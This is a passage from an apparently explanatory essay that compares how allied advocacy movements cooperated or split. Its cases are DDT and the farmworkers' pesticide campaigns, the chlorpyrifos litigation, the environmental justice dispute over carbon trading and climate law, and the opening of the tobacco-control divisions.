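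Disarmament groups mainly played a supporting role. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had backed the Freeze, lobbied to expand compensation, while residents of New Mexico and St. Louis and Navajo uranium workers led the campaign. Compensation did nothing to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so it was not a remedy for both groups' concerns. That probably made it easier to pass, since senators could vote for it without opposing nuclear weapons. The 2025 law that expanded the payments also provided billions of dollars for new nuclear weapons programmes.

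## When did wildlife campaigners and farmworkers cooperate against pesticides?

In the late 1960s two American campaigns opposed the insecticide DDT. Scientists on Long Island sued to protect birds, and a farmworkers' union in California organised a boycott to protect grape pickers. By 1972 both had won much of what they wanted, but they had mostly worked separately. Banning DDT also put farmworkers at risk, because its most likely replacements could poison people more quickly.

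### Why a ban could help birds and hurt pickers

Farmers liked DDT because it was cheap and kept killing insects long after they sprayed it. That persistence also caused the damage that alarmed biologists. DDT travels through air and water, and animals store it in their bodies because it dissolves in fat. A fish accumulates DDT from the many small creatures it eats, and an osprey accumulates it from the many fish it eats, so concentrations rise up the food chain.

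A scientist in England measured peregrine falcon eggs in museum collections and found that the shells were about 18 percent thinner from 1947 on, just after DDT came into worldwide use. American researchers then gave DDT to captive kestrels, which laid eggs with shells 15 percent thinner than those of kestrels fed clean food. Charles Wurster, one of the Long Island scientists, describes both studies in the Environmental Defense Fund's *DDT wars and the birth of EDF* (2015).

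Organophosphates, a group of insecticides that includes parathion, break down sooner, but they disable cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need to work. A heavy dose causes nausea, sweating and trouble breathing, and can kill. Pickers brush against sprayed leaves and breathe the residue all day. A consumer would have to eat several hundred pounds of peaches or oranges a day to match a picker's dose, according to a California study quoted in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1971* (1972), the record of a hearing on a pesticide bill.

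Wildlife campaigners had their own reasons to worry about the organophosphates that replaced DDT, so the trade-off between birds and workers was not clear-cut. Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring* turned many Americans against DDT, but Davis (2014), in *Banned*, a history of pesticides and toxicology, points out that she recognised organophosphates were far more toxic to both wildlife and people. Davis also cites a 2013 report of a study that linked the decline of American grassland birds more closely to acutely toxic pesticides than to habitat loss.

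The wildlife campaigners also only loosely count as campaigners against long-term risks, since ospreys were already disappearing. They count because they were concerned about contamination that would spread far from the fields and last for years after spraying stopped.

### The lawsuits over DDT

Wurster's group filed its first lawsuit in 1966, against a county commission that was spraying DDT on Long Island marshes to control mosquitoes. A judge stopped the spraying for a year, then dismissed the case because the scientists lacked standing, the legal right to sue. They had no financial stake in the outcome and could not represent birds. But the commission never sprayed DDT again. In 1967, ten people founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) to bring more such cases.

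A farmworker joined the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) as a petitioner in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Department of Health, Education and Welfare* (1970). EDF had asked the department to forbid any DDT residue on raw crops, and the department had rejected the request. The farmworker said that frequent contact with DDT on the job was dangerous. The other petitioners were five young mothers who were breastfeeding or planned to. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ordered the department to publish EDF's proposal and begin considering it.

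This was the clearest example of the two camps sharing lawyers and evidence. The attorneys, Edward Berlin and James Moorman, also represented EDF in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Hardin* (1970). The same court decided that case on the same day, ruling that conservation groups had standing to challenge the Agriculture Department's inaction on DDT. EDF's earlier trouble with standing may help explain why it sued alongside people who could describe a personal injury. Both camps could also use the evidence on residues. Mothers' milk contained up to twice the daily intake of DDT that the World Health Organization considered safe. Contaminated milk gave parents a reason to care about a much wider problem, as it had with strontium-90 in the 1950s.

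But the worker took part as an individual, and no union joined the case. Farm labour was also not among the petitioners in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), the decision that forced the government to begin cancelling DDT's remaining registrations. EDF's co-petitioners were the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society and a Michigan environmental council.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had taken over pesticide regulation in December 1970, then held seven months of hearings. The main parties, according to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), were companies that made DDT products, the Agriculture Department, EDF and the EPA. No farmworkers' organisation was among them, though some of the 125 witnesses may well have raised the dangers to farmworkers.

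### The farmworkers' boycott and contracts

The United Farm Workers (UFW), led by César Chávez, became involved in the pesticide issue through a labour dispute with California grape growers. Its predecessors went on strike in September 1965 and called a consumer boycott that December. The historian Shana Bernstein writes in *Unions can help beyond their membership. César Chávez proved it* (2023) that Jessica Govea, aged 19, joined the union's legal team in 1967 and convinced its chief lawyer, Jerry Cohen, that pesticide poisoning mattered as much as pay and housing.

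The union sued to see growers' spray records and told a Senate subcommittee about pesticides in 1969. That spring it also pressed supermarkets to test grapes for residues, including DDT. This gave shoppers a reason to fear the same chemicals that farmworkers did. EDF's lawyers were also arguing that DDT in food endangered consumers, so the two campaigns were presenting similar evidence to much the same public.

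By the summer of 1970, most of the large growers around Delano, California, had agreed to most of the union's demands. Contracts with 150 table grape growers banned DDT, parathion, aldrin and other pesticides, according to HfE Observatories, an environmental humanities network. EHN, an environmental news outlet, reports that the first contracts also set up health committees led by workers. The ban on parathion kept growers from replacing DDT, which endangered wildlife, with a pesticide that was more dangerous to the union's members.

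The historian Erik Loomis, in a review quoted in *Ghostworkers and Greens* (2018), says that the 1970 contract "laid critical groundwork" for the environmental groups' final push against DDT. The contract may have helped by showing that growers could manage without DDT. But EDF had already asked the government in October 1969 to cancel DDT's registrations. The contracts also covered little of the DDT still in use, because more than 80 percent of it was used on cotton between 1970 and 1972.

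### What officials knew about the substitutes

On 14 June 1972 the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled nearly all remaining uses of DDT, effective at the end of the year. The official who presided over the hearings had recommended keeping most of them. Ruckelshaus disagreed because DDT persisted, spread and accumulated in fat, and because it might cause cancer in people. He conceded that the alternatives might be more toxic in the short run, according to *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld his order.

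A year earlier, in May 1971, the EPA had received a more specific warning from Donald Kwalick, who directed a New Jersey study under contract to the agency. Kwalick reported that organophosphates caused over 60 percent of the state's reported pesticide poisonings. Kwalick expected more poisonings, some possibly fatal, as organophosphates replaced DDT, and called for intensive education and "stringent control" of the chemicals' purchase and use to prevent them.

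Ruckelshaus responded mainly with education. He delayed the ban for six months to allow "an orderly transition to substitute pesticides" (EPA, *DDT Ban Takes Effect*, 1972). During that time the EPA and the Agriculture Department developed Project Safeguard, a programme to teach farmers how to use the highly toxic replacements.

Such training could help the person spraying, but it did much less for pickers who entered the field days or weeks later. In 1963 many workers fell ill after entering fields sprayed with parathion 33 days earlier, although the rules treated two weeks as safe. Later research suggested that sunlight had turned the residue into something more toxic. Another California report, also written for the EPA, found that outbreaks occurred even when growers followed every rule.

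Farmworkers' advocates made these points to the Senate the day after Ruckelshaus announced the ban. A. V. Krebs of the Agribusiness Accountability Project appeared with Jerry Berman, a lawyer, and Valerie Kantor of Migrant Legal Action. Berman said "we have supported that ban", but warned that chemical companies would now press for greater use of organophosphates.

Krebs wanted the law to require a safe waiting period before workers went back into a sprayed field, instead of leaving the decision to the EPA. As evidence that the agency could not be trusted to set one, he cited the organophosphate ethion. California made citrus workers wait 30 days after ethion was sprayed, while the EPA's guidance set no waiting period.

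The Sierra Club, EDF and the National Audubon Society testified on the same bill that day, so the two camps shared a hearing and an interest in stricter regulation. DDT's defenders had long argued that the alternatives were more hazardous to users. Farmworkers' advocates could have joined them in opposing the ban, but instead asked for protection from the substitutes. On the outcome scale, the years from 1965 to 1972 count as parallel work, with some contact between the camps and no open opposition.

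The number of farmworkers harmed by the ban is uncertain. Davis writes that farmers turned to organophosphates after the ban, and calls this one of the great ironies of American environmentalism. But annual use of DDT had already fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, partly because insects had become resistant and better alternatives had appeared. Much of the switch to other pesticides therefore happened before Ruckelshaus banned DDT, so the ban cannot have caused all the poisonings in the 1970s.

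The benefit to birds is better documented. Bald eagles, peregrines and ospreys recovered over the following decades. According to a piece in Environmental Law Reporter (1974), the decision was also the first time a citizens' group had permanently stopped an environmentally damaging activity nationwide and had an appeals court affirm it.

### How close were the two movements?

Historians differ over how much the movements had in common. *Ghostworkers and Greens* (Tompkins, 2016), a history of their joint campaigns, emphasises cooperation. Both movements worried about pesticides' effects on human health, and people inside the organisations who worked to connect the two movements used that shared concern as a basis for exchanging information and resources.

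Loomis explains in a review of the book that each side also needed the other. Farmworkers had little political power, partly because the labour laws of the 1930s excluded them, so they needed middle-class allies. Environmental groups needed farmworkers to answer the charge that they were hostile to working people.

Laura Pulido, in *Environmentalism and Economic Justice*, puts more weight on racism and poverty. She presents the UFW's pesticide campaign as a struggle by highly marginalised workers, as much for identity as for a contract. In her other main case, a Hispano grazing cooperative in New Mexico openly fought mainstream environmentalists over land set aside for elk hunting. *Latinx Environmentalism*, a survey of the wider movement, reports that Latino organisers founded their own groups because they felt alienated from mostly white organisations devoted to wilderness and conservation.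 Robert Gordon also examined the union's place in environmental politics in *Poisons in the Fields* (1999).

Pulido and Tompkins disagree partly because they study different periods. Pulido's account of the UFW covers 1965 to 1971, when the boycott and the DDT lawsuits ran at the same time with few formal links. The alliances that Tompkins follows most closely formed in the 1980s or later.

For years, white suburban environmentalists and Latino farmworkers in Arizona campaigned against pesticides at different times and did not work together. They formed an alliance in the mid-1980s, after pesticides began drifting from fields into the growing suburbs, and the state passed an Environmental Quality Act in 1986. In California, environmentalists and farmworkers both fought Governor George Deukmejian's attempts to loosen regulation. They stayed on good terms, but their different priorities kept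 them from cooperating closely.

The campaign against the fumigant methyl bromide is a better example of groups with different concerns wanting the same measure. The gas can poison people who work with it, and it damages the ozone layer. When growers resisted the limits that the United States had accepted under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, farmworkers and environmentalists in Florida and California jointly opposed the growers. The alliance pushed growers to look for alternatives but did not end the chemical's use.

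Loomis thinks accounts of a natural alliance can go too far, and faults Tompkins for not discussing a 1990 letter in which the Southwest Organizing Project accused large environmental groups of racism. Even so, the Arizona and methyl bromide campaigns show that wildlife campaigners and farmworkers did cooperate, though later and more locally than their shared opposition to DDT might suggest.

### The campaign against chlorpyrifos

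Chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate that Dow Chemical sold widely, gave the camps a common target for much longer. The journalist Lee Fang reports in *The Pesticide Industry vs. Consumers* that many of the farmworkers who handled sprayed produce had headaches, seizures and vomiting. Studies found more developmental disorders and low birth weights among babies whose mothers had high levels of the chemical in their bodies. Chlorpyrifos also drifted into schools and homes, and workers carried it back to their families on their clothes.

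The environmental groups in this campaign worried mainly about damage to children's brains, whereas EDF had started with harm to birds. Environmental and farmworker groups were now trying to protect many of the same people, and banning chlorpyrifos on food would serve both. This probably made cooperation easier, but it also makes the case weaker evidence that groups with different concerns can work together.

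By 2005, wildlife campaigners and farmworkers were suing together over organophosphates and similar dangers to farm children. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large environmental group, announced a case against the EPA in *Farm Children Threatened by Toxic Pesticides, According to Lawsuit*, with the UFW and the Pesticide Action Network among the plaintiffs. NRDC and the Farmworker Justice Fund both supplied lawyers, so the two sides worked together much more closely than in EDF's 1970 case, which included a single worker.

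The allies had far less money than the industry. Over about a decade, Pesticide Action Network spent some $21,000 on lobbying in Sacramento, while Dow spent more than $1.2 million. A scientist from the network recalled to Fang that at a 2007 hearing there on whether California should list chlorpyrifos as a reproductive hazard, critics got one or two minutes each to speak, while five Dow scientists got five to ten. The state did not list the chemical.

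NRDC and the Pesticide Action Network had also petitioned the EPA for a national ban, which the agency at first refused. In 2016 it concluded that it had to ban chlorpyrifos on food, but the next year it postponed any ban until at least 2022, saying it needed more study. A court ordered a ban in 2018, according to My Backyard News' *Victory*, but the litigation continued. In 2021 an appeals court gave the EPA 60 days to issue a final decision, in a case brought by farmworker, Latino and environmental groups. A dissenting judge objected that the majority had overridden the agency's technical judgement.

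That August the EPA announced a ban on chlorpyrifos on food, following California's lead. In NRDC's *Latina Farmworkers Speak Out about the Hazards of Life in California's Fields*, a farmworker organiser named Garcia credited the victory to "everyone" working together, including national organisations. Garcia had an interest in praising the alliance, but the list of plaintiffs supports the claim that it was broad.

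The chlorpyrifos ban took effect in 2022 but did not last. After a court ruled against the ban, the EPA said it would restore it but missed its own target date, according to *EPA Sued for Allowing Nerve-Agent Pesticides on Our Fruit and Vegetables*, a statement by the environmental law organisation Earthjustice. The agency had also proposed ending almost all uses of two other organophosphates, acephate and dimethoate, but had not completed either plan. The statement is undated, so it does not establish whether the chlorpyrifos ban had returned by late 2026.

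Earthjustice issued the statement when it sued the EPA again, on behalf of clients that included Farmworker Justice, Alianza Nacional de Campesinas and NRDC. The groups wanted a court to make the agency answer their 2021 petition, and they complained that the EPA had done nothing about the other organophosphates. Restricting the whole class would make it harder for growers to replace one nerve poison with another, a substitution that the farmworkers' advocates had feared in 1972.

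## Why did climate groups and environmental justice groups split over carbon trading?

In 1972 farmworkers' advocates supported the ban on DDT even though its replacements endangered pickers. Environmental justice groups were much less willing to accept carbon trading. Most large American climate organisations favoured it in the 2000s as an affordable way to slow warming, while groups from polluted neighbourhoods fought it in court and at United Nations conferences. The two sides later cooperated, mainly in New York, on a law that served both.

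### How total emissions can fall while one neighbourhood gains nothing

Under carbon trading, also called cap and trade, a government limits the total carbon dioxide that a group of companies may release. It gives away or sells permits that add up to this cap, and lowers the cap over time. A company that emits less than its permits allow can sell the spare ones.

Suppose two power plants each emit 100,000 tons a year, one in a poor city district and the other far from any town. The government sets a cap of 160,000 tons and gives each owner permits for 80,000. Cutting a ton costs $50 at the old city plant and $20 at the rural one. So the rural plant's owner cuts 40,000 tons, twice what the permits require, and sells the spare 20,000 permits to the city plant's owner for $35 each.

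| Tons of carbon dioxide a year | City plant | Rural plant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions before the cap | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Permits received | 80,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Emissions after the sale | 100,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |

Total emissions fall by a fifth. If each owner had cut 20,000 tons, together they would have spent $1.4 million. With the sale, the cuts cost $800,000, and each owner is $300,000 better off.

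Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so it makes no difference to the climate which plant cuts its emissions. It does matter to people who live near the plants, because burning fuel also releases soot and nitrogen oxides that harm them. If a plant in a city district buys permits instead of burning less fuel, its neighbours breathe the same pollution as before. Their air would have improved if every plant had been required to burn a fifth less fuel.

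Whether carbon trading helps or hurts poor districts depends on where cuts are cheapest. If the city plant had been cheaper to clean up, its neighbours would have gained more from trading than from equal cuts.

Many trading plans also let companies buy offsets, credits for reducing emissions outside the cap. In the Los Angeles Times' *Groups to fight plan for trading carbon emissions*, the campaigner Jane Williams warned that 11 planned power plants around Los Angeles could offset their emissions by planting trees in Manitoba. Trading could even increase local pollution. *The Climate Gap and the American Clean Energy Security Act* (2009) pointed out that where the air still met national standards, a plant's owner might find it cheaper to buy permits and increase production.

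### The 1990 letter

The two sides distrusted each other long before anyone proposed a national carbon market. In March 1990 the Southwest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, New Mexico, wrote to the heads of the country's largest environmental organisations, known as the Group of Ten. The letter's signers accused these organisations of cleaning up the environment "on the backs of working people", and especially of people of colour.

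Several of the complaints were about land. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument that included 13,000 acres of the Acoma people's ancestral holdings. Other conservation groups opposed sheep grazing by a Chicano enterprise in one of the poorest parts of the country. The signers also objected that the organisations had few people of colour in senior posts and took money from companies such as Exxon and Dow Chemical. They asked the organisations to stop operating in communities of colour within 60 days, and not to resume until people from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of each organisation's staff.

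The letter was both an invitation to join a wider struggle for justice and an accusation. The signers asked for a "frank and open dialogue", but they also wrote of the organisations' "racist and exclusionary practices". High Country News' *Letter of intent* argues that the letter was only an invitation.

The two kinds of group also used different tactics. The large organisations mostly lobbied Congress and filed lawsuits, while community groups confronted local polluters with petitions, rallies and sit-ins, as the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* reported that April.

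The letter didn't mention emissions trading, but one of its recipients, Fred Krupp of EDF, was about to make trading respectable. Krupp wanted environmentalists to work with business. He joined an electric company executive and the White House in backing a trading system for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, and Congress passed it later in 1990. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) describes how emissions then fell far below projections at a lower cost than expected. Many environmentalists concluded that the same method could work for carbon.

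### Early opposition in Bali and California

The campaign against carbon trading became international in December 2007, when activists at the UN climate conference in Bali formed the coalition Climate Justice Now! Its founding statement (Climate Justice Now!, 2007) listed carbon offsetting and carbon trading for forests among the "false solutions" that governments and companies were promoting. Many of its members came from campaigns on development and world trade. They worried more about poor countries and indigenous peoples' land than about soot in American cities, but they opposed the same policy as the American groups.

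Two months later, 18 community groups in California signed a declaration promising to "fight at every turn" any rule that let industries trade carbon emissions. The state had passed a law in 2006 to bring its emissions back to 1990 levels by 2020, and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger wanted a carbon market to help meet that target. NRDC and the Sierra Club did not sign the declaration and declined to comment on it.

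The community groups preferred a fee on carbon emissions. But in the example of the two plants, a fee of $35 a ton would also have left the city plant running as before, because paying it would have cost the owner less than cutting emissions, so local air pollution can't have been the groups' only objection to trading. They also distrusted offsets and the state's promises about money. Angela Johnson Meszaros, who co-chaired the state's environmental justice advisory committee with Williams, expected politicians to use permit revenue to cover budget shortfalls, whereas state law required them to spend revenue from a fee on the problem the fee was meant to address.

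The state went ahead with the market, and in 2009 several groups sued, including the Association of Irritated Residents from Delano, the farm town at the centre of the 1970 grape contracts. In 2011 a judge ruled that officials had not properly considered alternatives to trading. The officials redid the analysis, reached the same conclusion and opened the market in 2013.

### Who wrote the 2009 climate bill, and who opposed it

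The national campaign for carbon trading began as a negotiation with industry. In January 2007, companies and environmental organisations announced the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which brought together more than two dozen chief executives in all. Its members included EDF, NRDC, the Nature Conservancy and the Pew Center on Global Climate Change. Each member paid $100,000 a year and sent its leader to long bargaining sessions over targets, timetables and who would get permits. Skocpol lists no environmental justice groups among the members.

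Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that the bargaining favoured the companies. An executive could help write the bill inside USCAP and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental leaders had no such alternative and needed a deal more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions on free permits and offsets.

USCAP published its blueprint in January 2009. On 26 June the House of Representatives passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, by 219 votes to 212. According to statements collected by Senator Ed Markey's office, the bill's supporters included the head of the electricity company Exelon, and the United Auto Workers praised many of its provisions.

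Friends of the Earth tried to block the Waxman-Markey bill. According to The Nation's *Friends of the Earth Score Energy Bill as "Step Backward"*, the group complained that Shell and Duke Energy had helped write the bill and that it would remove the EPA's power to act on warming. The day before the vote, Gaworecki (2009) blamed the coal industry for weakened targets and "massive offsets" in *Greenpeace opposes Waxman-Markey*. The offsets came to as much as 2 billion tons a year. A coalition of environmental and social justice groups warned that American emissions might therefore rise until 2026, according to River Resource Hub's *Offsets in Climate Bill Undermine Clean Energy, Green Jobs*.

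Some opponents feared that cap-and-trade would leave communities of colour with polluting plants while national emissions fell, as Chen reported in *Cap-and-trade hits Capitol Hill* (2009). The Energy Justice Network signed a critical joint statement with Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. In August 2009, more than 300 religious, human rights, social justice and environmental groups asked the Senate for a much stronger bill, according to Common Dreams' *300+ Groups Ask Senate for Stronger Climate Bill* (2009).

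The dispute over Waxman-Markey was only partly between climate groups and environmental justice groups. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth objected mainly that the bill would do too little about warming, which was also the main concern of the bill's supporters. Mother Jones' *Climate Bill* (2009) reports that no other major environmental group opposed the House bill, and that the Sierra Club, NRDC and EDF all welcomed the Senate version when it cleared a committee that November.

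### Why the bill failed in the Senate

Supporters needed 60 of the 100 senators to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block a bill, and they never came close. Every Republican eventually refused to support any version, as did some Democrats from states that depended on coal or oil. In July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill.

Skocpol blames a strategy of private bargaining that no longer suited American politics. USCAP's leaders assumed that business support would bring Republican votes. But the new Tea Party movement was pushing Republicans to the right, and in the summer of 2009 its activists filled local meetings with protests against the bill.

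She compares the climate campaign with the one for health insurance reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer and community groups, spent $47 million over two years, much of it on networks in dozens of states that kept pressing nervous Democrats to vote yes. The climate campaign spent more but had no comparable networks. Clean Energy Works, one of its advertising and organising efforts, reportedly spent about $50 million on advertisements alone. In a national poll in May 2009, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

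Eric Pooley, a journalist who wrote a book about the campaign and then joined EDF, argued in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the campaign's strategy was sound but poorly executed. He said USCAP was the main reason the bill passed the House, but campaigners had no time to build a grassroots movement before the opportunity ended. He also conceded that many environmental groups with strong local networks had stayed out of the campaign because the bill's substance didn't excite them.

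Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, put most of the campaigners' share of the blame on President Obama. He argued in Grist that Democrats should have used reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only 51 votes. According to Pooley's book, Reid considered this in March 2009, but Krupp and the head of Duke Energy talked him out of it. Skocpol replied in *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted that April to rule the procedure out for climate legislation. If so, Democrats probably never had the 51 votes to pass a bill that way.

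Other critics doubted that any strategy would have worked. Time wrote that there was "no path to 60 in 2009", and Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) noted that hardly any political analysts had foreseen the Tea Party. The comparison with health care is also weaker than it looks, because Democrats had campaigned for health reform for decades and could pass it without Republicans.

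The groups that opposed the bill from the left probably didn't cause it to fail. It lacked votes from conservatives and from senators from coal and oil states, few of whom would have preferred a tougher bill. But Skocpol and Pooley, who disagree about almost everything else, both describe a campaign without enough organised local support. Environmental justice groups might have supplied some of that support, but the bill gave them little reason to.

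The climate activist Bill McKibben raised a different objection in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*. He argued that a partial health reform still helps some patients, but a weak carbon law might not slow warming enough to matter. People who think this way have a good reason to oppose a compromise even when they share the aims of those who drafted it.

### What the climate foundations paid for

Foundation money had strengthened the side that wanted to bargain. In August 2007 *Design to Win*, a report commissioned by several environmental foundations, estimated that donors were giving about $200 million a year to the most important climate work and called for $600 million more. Its priorities included a cap on carbon emissions in the United States and Europe. Foundations then committed more than $1.1 billion over five years through a new organisation, ClimateWorks, according to the journalists Petra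 Bartosiewicz and Marissa Miley, whom Skocpol quotes. That money was for work around the world, not only for the American bill.

In the United States, large grants paid for experts and lobbyists at the big environmental organisations and helped EDF and NRDC take part in USCAP. This looks like channelling, since the funders chose moderate, professional groups and a policy designed to appeal to business. But Krupp had been working with companies since the 1980s, so the foundations expanded a strategy that some environmentalists already favoured.

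Groups in polluted neighbourhoods got very little environmental funding. About 1 percent of $1.34 billion in grants from 12 large environmental funders in 2016 and 2017 went to environmental justice organisations, according to a 2020 study by Ana Baptista and Adrienne Perovich for The New School's Tishman Environment and Design Center. The figure understates spending on environmental justice because it leaves out such work inside larger organisations, but it is a better measure of how much money community groups controlled.

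### Two coalitions in Copenhagen

While the Senate was considering the bill, the same quarrel divided campaigners at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. The political scientist Jennifer Hadden studied them through interviews, hundreds of hours of observation and network analysis, which maps the ties between organisations. *The fracturing of the climate network* (Busby, 2015), a review of the resulting book, describes two large coalitions with few members in common.

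The Climate Action Network, the older of the two, dated from the 1980s. Its members, mostly established environmental organisations, spoke of a scientific emergency and tried to influence delegates with technical advice. Climate Justice Now! focused more on how warming would affect poor countries, indigenous peoples and women, and turned increasingly to protest.

In *The Emergence of a Divided Civil Society Network*, Hadden (2015) found that divisions in the movement deepened as more organisations joined. Many newcomers had learned their methods elsewhere, including in the 1999 Seattle protests. Friends of the Earth and a few other groups had ties to both coalitions but were unable or unwilling to mediate between them.

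Hadden also tested whether these ties affected what groups did. Organisations with more ties in 2008 to groups that used protest and direct action were more likely to use those methods themselves in 2009. She found little support for other explanations, such as groups copying protests they had seen in the media. Measuring the ties a year earlier helps to show which came first, but it can't fully rule out that groups already drawn to protest had sought out like-minded partners.

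Climate justice activists held their own march, apart from the main one, which drew close to 100,000 people according to *Networks in Contention* (Hadden, 2015). They also kept about half a mile from the others outside the conference centre. After a few people broke windows that morning, police arrested more than 700. The climate justice coalition's direct action also led the organisers of the talks to sharply restrict both coalitions' access to the final days.

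Copenhagen was mostly parallel work on the outcome scale, though one side's tactics interfered with the other's. Busby thinks the split weakened the movement's influence but doubts that a united movement would have changed the result. The financial crisis and an American administration that was still getting established had made a binding treaty unlikely months before. Climate Justice Now! won over a few governments, including those of Bolivia and Venezuela, and moderate campaigners later adopted the language of climate justice.

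### Did California's market worsen local pollution?

Researchers used California's market to test the fear behind the two-plant example. In *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (2018), the epidemiologist Lara Cushing and colleagues compared emissions from regulated plants before trading began with those in its first three years, 2013 to 2015. Fifty-two percent of the plants emitted more greenhouse gases on average after trading began, although the state's total stayed under the cap. Neighbourhoods where nearby emissions rose had larger shares of poor residents and people of colour than those where emissions fell.

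The economists Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do environmental markets cause environmental injustice?* They compared plants in the market with plants outside it, and used a model of wind and weather to estimate where the pollution went. The gap in pollution between disadvantaged areas and the rest of the state had been widening before the market opened in 2013, and it narrowed afterward.

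Cushing and colleagues examined whether emissions near poor neighbourhoods went up or down, which is what residents experience. But the economy was recovering from a recession in those years, so some plants might have increased production even without the market. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng tried to isolate the market's own effect, which makes theirs the better evidence on whether trading caused harm. Their result depends on the assumption that plants outside the market show what would have happened to those inside it. Both findings could be true if emissions near some poor neighbourhoods rose but would have risen more without the market.

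Residents also objected that a carbon market could narrow the gap in pollution without closing it, and that it gives nobody a right to cleaner air in a particular place. Neither study could settle these objections.

In 2017 California's politicians dealt with the two concerns in separate laws. One extended the carbon market to 2030. The other, AB 617, required air monitoring in heavily polluted communities, local plans to cut emissions, and faster installation of modern pollution controls at older industrial plants. Governor Jerry Brown wanted a two-thirds vote to protect the market from legal challenges, and AB 617 helped win over legislators from polluted districts.

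Many environmental justice groups still opposed the extension because it kept offsets and stopped local air agencies from setting their own carbon dioxide limits for plants in the market. EDF and NRDC supported it. The pairing gave each camp something but did not produce a joint campaign. In September 2025 the state extended the market again, to 2045. By then, the open opposition that began in 2008 had won a separate law for neighbourhoods but had not stopped carbon trading.

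### New York's 2019 climate law

In New York, community groups helped design the state's climate law from the beginning. They joined unions and environmental organisations in a coalition called NY Renews, which had more than 180 member groups by 2019. Its bill combined limits on emissions with guaranteed spending in poor and polluted communities. The State Assembly passed versions of it several times, but the Republican-led State Senate did not. Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2018, which gave the bill a chance of passing, and the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act became law the following July.

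The act requires the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 40 percent by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050. Disadvantaged communities must receive at least 35 percent of the benefits of clean energy spending, with a goal of 40 percent. Regulators must also ensure their climate rules don't add to pollution in those communities. The act came much closer than Waxman-Markey to a remedy both groups could share, because it covered local air pollution as well as total carbon emissions.

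The coalition had to compromise too. It had wanted a firmer guarantee of 40 percent and stronger protections for workers. But its members had agreed on their demands before the final negotiations, so they could accept a weaker law together.

New York missed a deadline at the start of 2024 for the main regulations under its climate law, and in January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul delayed a plan to sell emission permits and spend the proceeds on clean energy. That March the Sierra Club sued together with community and environmental justice groups, including WE ACT for Environmental Justice and PUSH Buffalo, to make the state carry out the law. In October a judge ordered the state to issue the rules by February 2026, and the state appealed. The lawsuit put these groups on the same side as a national environmental organisation, whereas similar groups in California had gone to court to stop a carbon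 market.

### The 2022 federal law and the dispute over permits

Congress avoided carbon trading when it passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022. The law relied mainly on tax credits for clean energy, which allowed Democrats to use reconciliation and pass it in the Senate with only their own votes. It also included $3 billion in grants for environmental justice projects.

Most large climate organisations celebrated the law. Environmental justice groups were divided because it also rewarded carbon capture and tied new wind and solar projects on federal land and at sea to further oil and gas leasing. The Climate Justice Alliance, a national network of community groups, opposed the law.

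The sharper dispute was over a second bill, which Democratic leaders had promised to support in return for the vote of Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia. The bill was meant to shorten environmental reviews and speed up permits for energy projects, including the Mountain Valley gas pipeline through his state. More than 650 groups asked Congress to reject it. Residents near proposed pipelines and refineries often depend on those reviews to learn about a project and challenge it in court.

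Some climate advocates were more sympathetic to faster permitting, because slow permits also delay the power lines that carry wind and solar electricity to cities. They thought faster permits could reduce the danger of severe warming, even if some fossil fuel projects also benefited. The harm from those projects would fall on the people living beside them, as it does on people living near a power plant that buys permits to keep polluting.

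Manchin withdrew the proposal in September 2022 when it became clear that it lacked the votes. Many Republicans had also refused to support it, so its opponents on the left were only partly responsible for its defeat. Congress ordered approval of the pipeline anyway in June 2023, as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the clean energy tax credits early and took back the environmental justice grant money that the government had not yet committed.

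## Why did tobacco-control groups divide over deals with the industry and over e-cigarettes?

Ten years before environmental organisations bargained with companies over a climate bill, American anti-smoking groups fell out over whether to bargain with cigarette makers. They all wanted fewer people to smoke, but they disagreed about what to give the companies in return for regulation. A later dispute over e-cigarettes comes closer to a split between those concerned with present harms and those concerned with future dangers.

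### What the companies offered in 1997

In May 1994 Mississippi became the first state to sue the tobacco companies for the public cost of treating sick smokers. By the end of 1997, 41 states had sued. Whistleblowers and secret company documents were turning opinion against the industry. The companies had always fought lawsuits aggressively, but by 1996 they had begun secret talks with several state attorneys general, according to Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998). Their paper is the fullest early account of what followed, but it leans towards opponents of a deal because Bloch helped run one of the rival coalitions and Daynard had represented people suing the industry.

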